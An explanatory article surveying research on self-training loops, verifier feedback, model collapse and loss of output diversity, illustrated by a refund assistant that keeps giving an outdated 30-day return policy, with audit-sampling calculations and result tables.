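They found the same early rise and plateau when they retrained a small language model for 15 rounds on its own news summaries. A program kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Without this filter, scores fluctuated around their starting level. The scores measured overlap with reference texts, which is only a rough measure of accuracy.

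The proofs assume one fixed set of true coefficients. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a single true model may not exist for language, so the formulas cannot predict how fast a chatbot would approach its verifier's views.

### A fixed verifier moves the point of stagnation

In the numerical example, the estimate barely moves after round 5, even if the model keeps generating, filtering and retraining forever. If the verifier never changes, the system stagnates despite the outside check, and the verifier determines where it stops learning.

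A checker that the company built when the refund window was 30 days will accept "30 days" and reject the current "14 days". Training the refund assistant on the accepted answers would reinforce the outdated figure, even if the assistant had begun to learn the new one from customers.

Updating the verifier restarts learning. If the estimate is 0.5 and the accepted range becomes −1 to 1, the next two estimates are 0.14 and 0.04. The refund assistant may recover more slowly, because a verifier can only select from answers the assistant gives. After three full rounds of majority-vote training, the assistant answered "14 days" with a probability of 1.4%, so a verifier with the current policy would have to examine about 71 answers, on average, to find one it could accept. Giving the assistant the policy text would take much less work.

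### How well models use good corrections

For a correct check to help, the model must also change its next answer in response. *Feedback Friction* gave five models up to ten attempts at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback using the correct answer and, where one existed, the full solution. A filter masked the final answer in the feedback.

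Accuracy usually rose quickly over the first two to four rounds and then levelled off below the target, the accuracy a model would reach if it used all the sound feedback. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models remained 15–25% below the target. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options, when they could have crossed off each rejected option in turn.

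Another model, o4-mini, classified the errors that Claude 3.7, with and without extended reasoning, still made after ten attempts. Depending on the test, it labeled 62.8% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the answer was still wrong. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of its labels in a sample. The 100% figures are less certain because AIME has only 30 problems and few remained unsolved. The label also doesn't distinguish between failing to use feedback and lacking the skill to solve the problem. No model scored above 20% on multiplication in an unfamiliar number system, where the models may have lacked the skill to correct an error even after it was pointed out.

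The researchers looked for causes and found no clear link with the model's confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Making the answers more random hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed worked better, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

 

Newer studies partly confirm the problem. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 made only limited use of a teacher's feedback over several turns on four sets of hard reasoning problems. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions on four sets of tasks, and it found that 22% satisfied none of the requests in the feedback. Resistance varies a good deal between models. In programming, 48% of the revisions by Qwen3 Coder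 Flash were identical to the program that had just failed, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same program. Some revisions met every request but broke a requirement that the earlier answer had satisfied.

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. It tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, each with its own checklist. When the feedback named every item that an answer had failed, most large models met over 90% of the criteria by the fifth turn, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. Without such feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by only 1.8 points, to 31.3%. These results fit those of *Feedback Friction* if success depends on how much work the correction leaves to the model. A checklist item can state what is missing, whereas a model given a hint about a wrong step must still find the rest of the solution.

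Improvement from retrying can also be mistaken for learning from feedback. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing unguided retries, retries with feedback from the same model, and retries with feedback from the best available teacher model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved within ten attempts.

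| Task | Unguided retries | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.9 | 48.6 | 60.5 |
| Competitive programming | 52.8 | 57.0 | 68.7 |
| Language puzzles | 12.0 | 12.6 | 21.6 |
| Grid puzzles | 18.2 | 26.9 | 33.2 |

Feedback from the best teacher raised scores about 10 to 17 points above unguided retries, while a model's own feedback raised them 1 to 9 points. The last column somewhat overstates the gains because the best teacher for each model was chosen after the results were known. Gains varied more with the model receiving the feedback than with the teacher. A company may therefore gain less from buying a better checker than from choosing an assistant that can use corrections.

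A correction such as "The return window is 14 days" leaves the refund assistant almost nothing to work out, so it should be easier to use than a hint about algebra, but its wording could still cause problems. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six small models became more likely to repeat a failed command once the command and its error message were in their input. They repeated it exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from the command itself being in the input, which is another reason to leave the old figure out of a correction.

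### Auditing the refund assistant

The company can compare each answer with the policy in force on the date that applies to the customer, since someone who bought shoes before the change may still have 30 days. A program can check answers that contain a plain number of days, and staff can review a random sample of the rest.

If a fraction q of all answers is outdated, the chance that n independent checks find at least one outdated answer is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 3%, this chance is 78% with 50 checks and 99.8% with 200. The table also covers a flawed judge that approves nine out of ten outdated answers. The last column gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the outdated share when an accurate audit finds no outdated answers.

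| Answers checked | Accurate check finds an error | Flawed judge finds an error | Highest share after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 100 | 95% | 26% | 3.0% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 45% | 1.5% |

Finding no outdated answers in a sample of 50 is weak reassurance, since almost 6% of all answers could still be outdated. The sampled answers also have to come from separate conversations, because ten answers to one customer probably repeat the same figure.

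Sampling by topic makes the audit more sensitive. If refunds make up 2% of all questions and the assistant gets every one of them wrong, 50 checks across all topics have a 36% chance of missing the problem. A single accurate check of a refund answer would find it. The company should therefore start with the topics whose policies have just changed.

### Cost and questions without a checkable answer

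At two minutes per answer, 200 checks take one person almost seven hours. That is affordable for a monthly audit of return policies, but having a lawyer or doctor review long answers would cost far more. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) predicts that expert supervision will become more expensive as models produce more complex work. The paper tests whether a cheaper model can learn to imitate an expert's judgements from written feedback. Learning from feedback helped with the small model Qwen3-8B, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 the methods that put the feedback in the prompt generally did no better than just instructing the model to judge. The expert in the trial was another language model, so the results don't show how well the approach would work with people.

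Some questions have no answer to look up, such as whether a reply to an annoyed customer was kind enough. A company can break such a question into smaller ones, like whether the reply named the next step. *RefineBench* suggests that this can work, since specialists with doctorates judged 96.1% of a sample of its checklist items appropriate. But a checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and training on it would pull every reply towards their idea of a good one, so the replies could become narrower even as their scores rose.

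### Checkers that share the model's errors

A second language model is a cheap checker, but if it also learned the old 30-day policy, its errors will match the assistant's. In the audit table, 200 checks by such a model are less useful than 50 by someone who has the current policy.

Users can notice faults in an answer that a model misses. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without users' comments. On real conversations, a large model fixed 70% of the problems without the comments and 89% with them. A small model went from 26% to 53%. Revisions were judged on whether they fixed the problem that the user named, which favours those made with the comment. The results still show that the models often failed to find that problem themselves.

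A mistaken checker can also make a model give up correct answers. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes chemistry models that were told their answer was wrong, whether or not it was. They abandoned correct answers, most of all after preference training. A company that makes its assistant more responsive to corrections therefore depends more on the checker being right. If the checker still holds last year's policy, an assistant that correctly answers "14 days" may change its answer to "30 days".

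## Trials of fresh and varied data

A company can also add new outside data to its assistant's training, such as dialogues in which staff apply the 14-day policy. It can make the training data more varied, for example by asking about returns in many different ways. Or it can use a training method that preserves the variety already in the assistant's answers. Only new outside data can supply a changed fact, though people often treat the three remedies as one.

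Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give the underlying rule, known as the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

Here M is the unknown thing, D the available data, B the background knowledge, Y whatever a system computes from D and B, and I the information that one quantity carries about another. Processing D and B cannot add information about M, so rephrased questions, preserved answers and resampling cannot reveal a policy change made after the data was collected. More computation helps when the information is present but unused, such as when the new policy is in a folder that the assistant never searches. Outside data can be useless if it only repeats information the model already has.

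### Replacing data or adding to it

Shumailov and colleagues (2024) documented model collapse in successive models, each trained on its predecessor's output. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that rare cases disappear first because each generation samples them less often. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers need not discard the old data. In linear regression, squared error on new data grows in proportion to the number of training rounds if generated data replaces the old data, but stays below a fixed limit if generated data is added to the real data.

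Estimating a single average shows why. Suppose the first estimate comes from 100 real measurements, and each later round generates 100 values around the latest estimate. If the new values replace the old data, every round adds a sampling error of the same size, so after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first estimate. If the new values are added to the old data, they make up only 1/n of the data in round n, so they add only 1/n² as much error, and the total never exceeds 1.65 times the first. If the old data are discarded but round n generates 100n values, the error is 5.2 times the first after 100 rounds and still rising.

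Accumulation limits the damage but adds no knowledge, since the expected error never drops below that of the original 100 measurements. It would not help the refund assistant either, because the real dialogues that the company keeps date from the 30-day policy and contain the outdated figure.

Later papers agree that fully replacing real data with generated data is harmful and that real data helps, but they differ on how much real data a model needs. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% makes a qualitative difference. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can halt a model's progress. Both claims can be true, because a little real data may stop errors from growing over many generations even if a little generated data leaves some error that more data cannot remove. As of September 2026, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) was still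 seeking a bound on the amount of human data required.

*Position* (2026), a paper on communities whose languages have little digital text, states that nobody knows how common or severe the problem is in practice. It calls for protected datasets guaranteed to contain real data. Such a dataset could save rare expressions, but it would preserve old facts too unless someone kept it up to date.

### How much outside data corrects an error

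Zenil and colleagues use a simple model of the grounding share, the fraction of each update that comes from outside the loop:

Q_{t+1} = α_t P + (1 − α_t) Q_t

Q_t is the system's distribution of answers, P is the outside source's distribution, and α_t is the grounding share. Each update multiplies the difference between Q and P by 1 − α_t, so the fraction of the initial difference that remains is the product of these factors over all updates. A constant share of 5% leaves 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the initial difference after 20 updates. The table compares the constant share with two shrinking shares, counting updates from t = 1.

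| Outside share at update t | Error left after 20 updates | After 100 updates | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1) | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 52.4% | 50.5% | 50% |

The shares can therefore shrink towards zero and still remove the whole error, as long as their sum grows without limit. The shares 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64 and permanently leave half of the error.

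Suppose the refund assistant again starts by answering "30 days" 70% of the time, "14 days" 20% of the time and something else 10% of the time, and the answer in the outside data is always "14 days". If outside data makes up 5% of the training data at each update, "14 days" becomes the most common answer at the eighth update and reaches 71% of answers after 20 updates.

This assumes that the other 95% of each update reproduces the assistant's current answers. If that part instead comes from full majority-vote updates with β = 1, then under the sharpening formula the probability of "30 days" rises to 92%, where the outside data balances the votes, and stays there however long training continues. The outside share would have to exceed about 32% for "14 days" to win. Both models are simplified, so these exact figures mean little for a real system, but they show that a share that is ample in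 one loop can be far too small in another.

The grounding-share model also assumes that the outside source is fixed and correct. If the source is last year's policy document, the assistant converges on "30 days" just as reliably. If the policy changes again after 100 updates, a constant 5% share halves the new error in 14 updates. A share of 1/(t + 1) is below 1% when the policy changes, and takes about 100 updates to do the same. For facts that change, a steady supply of outside data is safer than a large initial amount.

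### Losing rare answers by chance

A loop can lose a rare answer even if nothing in it favours common answers. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) studies corpora that a model repeatedly regenerates from its own statistics. A word with frequency p is missing from a new batch of M words with probability (1 − p)^M. The same formula applies to whole dialogues. If one in 100 of the assistant's dialogues mentions an exception for faulty goods, the exception will be missing from 37% of batches of 100 sampled dialogues and 0.7% of batches of 500.

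When the new batch replaces the whole corpus, a form missing from it cannot return. The form's expected share doesn't fall, because in other batches it can turn up two or three times, but a form that becomes more common can still disappear later. Zenil and colleagues calculate the average loss of variety using V = 1 − Σ p², the probability that two randomly chosen outputs differ. Each round of N samples removes a fraction 1/N of V on average, so with N = 100 half of the variety is gone after 69 rounds. If the company replaces only a tenth of the corpus each time, a form missing from the new batch loses only a tenth of its share.

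Riis proves these results for models that predict each word from a fixed number of preceding words, and does not claim that modern language models follow them exactly. The theory describes how a model's output narrows and does not address its accuracy. In a demonstration on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, rare three-word sequences disappeared over ten generations. The model then had to rely on shorter contexts, which made its prose more generic. A neural network seldom gives a sequence a probability of exactly zero, so the sequences it loses may not be gone permanently.

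### Where training narrows a model's answers

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, looked for the stage at which a real model loses variety. They used the open 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, because the developers had published the intermediate versions. All versions start from the same base model. "Think" was trained to reason at length before answering, "Instruct" was trained to answer directly, and "RL-Zero" went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The team drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

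| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93 |

Think's fine-tuning data came from two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider mix of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steeper early loss in Think to its narrow data. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a similar finding that models become more fragile when their synthetic data comes from a few sources instead of many.

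However, the comparison doesn't isolate the number of sources, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model and also differed in format and content. Instruct recovered a median of 40% of the diversity Think had lost at that stage, which shows that a narrowed model can regain variety. But later training removed most of the gain, and the two versions ended up about equally diverse. In these models, the data seems to have affected when the answers narrowed more than how narrow they finally became.

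Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate these from real narrowing, the team compared diversity among all answers with diversity among correct answers only. On one instruction-following test, 83% of the loss remained among the correct answers. The figure was 57–64% in mathematics, 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on another. Depending on the task, a drop in overall diversity can therefore be mostly harmful narrowing or mostly the removal of errors.

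Measuring only wording would have missed much of the narrowing. On creative writing, Think's diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while its diversity of vocabulary and phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Turning off Think's reasoning lowered accuracy by 8 to 32 points on six tasks and left the answers about as similar to one another as before, so the narrowing was in the weights.

### Rehearsing every correct solution

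Training can also narrow a model to one correct solution when a problem has several. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark for measuring this. Its tasks include colouring graphs, writing programs and choosing ingredients under constraints. A program checks whether each answer is correct and identifies which solution it is. The diversity measure is V calculated over correct answers alone, or the probability that two correct answers are different solutions. It is 0.5 for a model that splits its correct answers evenly between two solutions and zero for one that always gives the same solution.

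The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task, rewarding correct answers. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 programming problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, it did so on as few as 22.

In the idealised optimum, solutions with equal rewards keep their relative proportions, so the reward does not explain why some are lost. Real training uses a few samples at a time. A solution that happens to appear more often gets more reinforcement, which makes it appear even more often in the next batch. Once a solution becomes rare, it is seldom sampled, so training has little opportunity to restore it.

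Re:Max, the method that d'Aliberti and colleagues propose, stores one verified example of each solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. Its extra loss for a question x is

L = −(1/|B|) Σ log π(e|x) / |e|

where B is the set of stored solutions to that question and |e| is the length of example e in tokens. A solution found once thus gets as much rehearsal as one found a hundred times.

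On Qwen2.5-0.5B, Re:Max improved both accuracy and variety. Averaged over the five kinds of task, pass@8 was 90% higher than with a standard algorithm, and the effective number of different correct solutions was 1.9 times as large. When the team rehearsed solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them, instead of equally, overall accuracy was about the same but variety was lower. The gain in accuracy therefore probably came from repeated training on correct answers, and the gain in variety partly from weighting them equally.

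A penalty for moving away from the original model also preserves diversity, but on average it reduced accuracy more than Re:Max did for the same diversity. The exceptions were programming and ingredient choice, where the original model already had many solutions to preserve.

One experiment came close to testing adaptability. The team took eight answers from a model, removed an option from the task, such as a colour or an ingredient, and checked which of the answers were still valid. Models trained with rehearsal were more likely to have a valid answer left. Keeping answers varied can evidently provide a fallback when circumstances change, as long as something outside the model identifies which answers are still valid.

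Rehearsal could have the opposite effect when a fact changes, because examples stored under the old policy would keep "30 days" in the training data until someone removed them. Rehearsal also can't preserve a solution that the model never finds, as d'Aliberti and colleagues acknowledge.

Much larger models also give a narrow range of answers on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and got all 1,024 answers right, but 95.1% of the pairs of answers to the same problem were identical. Even 512 attempts per problem missed many known solutions. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model alone. These tests involved no training, so they can't show what made the large models' answers narrow.

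### Varying the internal signal

Developers without an answer key can vary the model's own signals instead. In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model answers each mathematics problem and a rephrased version of it, and the majority answer to one version serves as the label for the other. Another version of the method takes its labels from a teacher whose weights are a slowly changing average of the model's own. The teacher is a compromise between votes from the current model, which can drift as the model does, and votes from a frozen copy, which never improve.

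The table gives accuracy in percent for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on the 7,500 MATH problems or on about 14,000 problems from DAPO.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 after MATH | MATH500 after DAPO | GSM8K after MATH | GSM8K after DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.2 | 71.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Answer key | 78.6 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 85.1 |
| Majority vote | 77.4 | 73.4 | 90.1 | 64.1 |
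| Rephrased questions | 78.8 | 73.8 | 91.3 | 75.9 |
| Slow teacher | 78.0 | 77.8 | 88.9 | 91.9 |
| Both | 78.6 | 79.2 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

All the methods did about equally well after training on MATH. On DAPO, however, training with rephrased questions alone still collapsed, while training with the slow teacher remained stable. Training with the answer key kept a clear lead on MATH500 but not on the easier GSM8K.

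Rephrasing may help as much by adding questions as by allowing labels to be exchanged. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 89.8% on GSM8K after training on the original MATH questions alone, 93.5% after training on both versions of each question with ordinary majority votes, and 93.7% with exchanged labels. The rephrasings came from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, so the data was not purely the trained model's own. The reward was still internal because the larger model supplied wording but no answers.

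Rephrasing a question can expose an error that depends on the wording, but it does little to expose an outdated figure that the refund assistant gives under every wording.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, combined votes and self-certainty in one reward. Each signal can fail in its own way, and they hoped that one would limit the damage from the other. They rescaled the two rewards separately so that neither dominated. When Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on votes alone, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 71.8% to zero between updates 120 and 140. Training on self-certainty alone shrank its answers to templates of about 100 tokens. With the combined reward, accuracy collapsed later, falling from 56.6% to 1.1% between updates 240 and 260.

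Adding a penalty prevented collapse for the rest of the experiment. The penalty limits how much an update can change the probabilities of the 2% of tokens in each batch that contribute most to the loss of entropy. After 340 updates, the 1.5-billion-parameter model retained 88.9% of its peak accuracy on GSM8K and a 3-billion-parameter model retained 95.2%. With an answer key, both retained about 98%.

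These results are encouraging for stability, but they come from single runs, and the method needs a model that already gets some answers right. A later collapse also remains possible. The runs drew about 43,000 problems, including repeats, while the most stable majority-vote run of He and colleagues did not collapse until after about 68,000.

Training can be stable without adding new knowledge. If every internal signal supports the wrong answer "30 days", combining them only trains the model on that answer more reliably.

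### When one answer is correct

Variety is a poor goal for a question with one correct answer, such as the length of the return window. Re:Max avoids preserving errors only because its verifier keeps wrong answers out of the store. A penalty for moving away from the original model applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it would also help to preserve an error such as "30 days".

A diversity score can be misleading by itself. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but answered 50–61% of GSM8K problems correctly, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. Agreement among answers does not guarantee accuracy either. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, a majority vote among 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer for every model Karouzos and colleagues tested.

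Creative writing has no single correct answer, so a narrower range of output is a loss. A language model judge preferred stories by the Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but the diversity of those stories had fallen by 63%.

Varied sources can also disagree about a fact. If the company trains its assistant on policy documents from the last five years, those documents add variety but also bring back the old 30-day window. Varied questions with the same, current answer are more useful. Staff could write 14-day answers to questions about shoes, gifts and the returns page, so that the correction covers the different situations where the old figure might survive.
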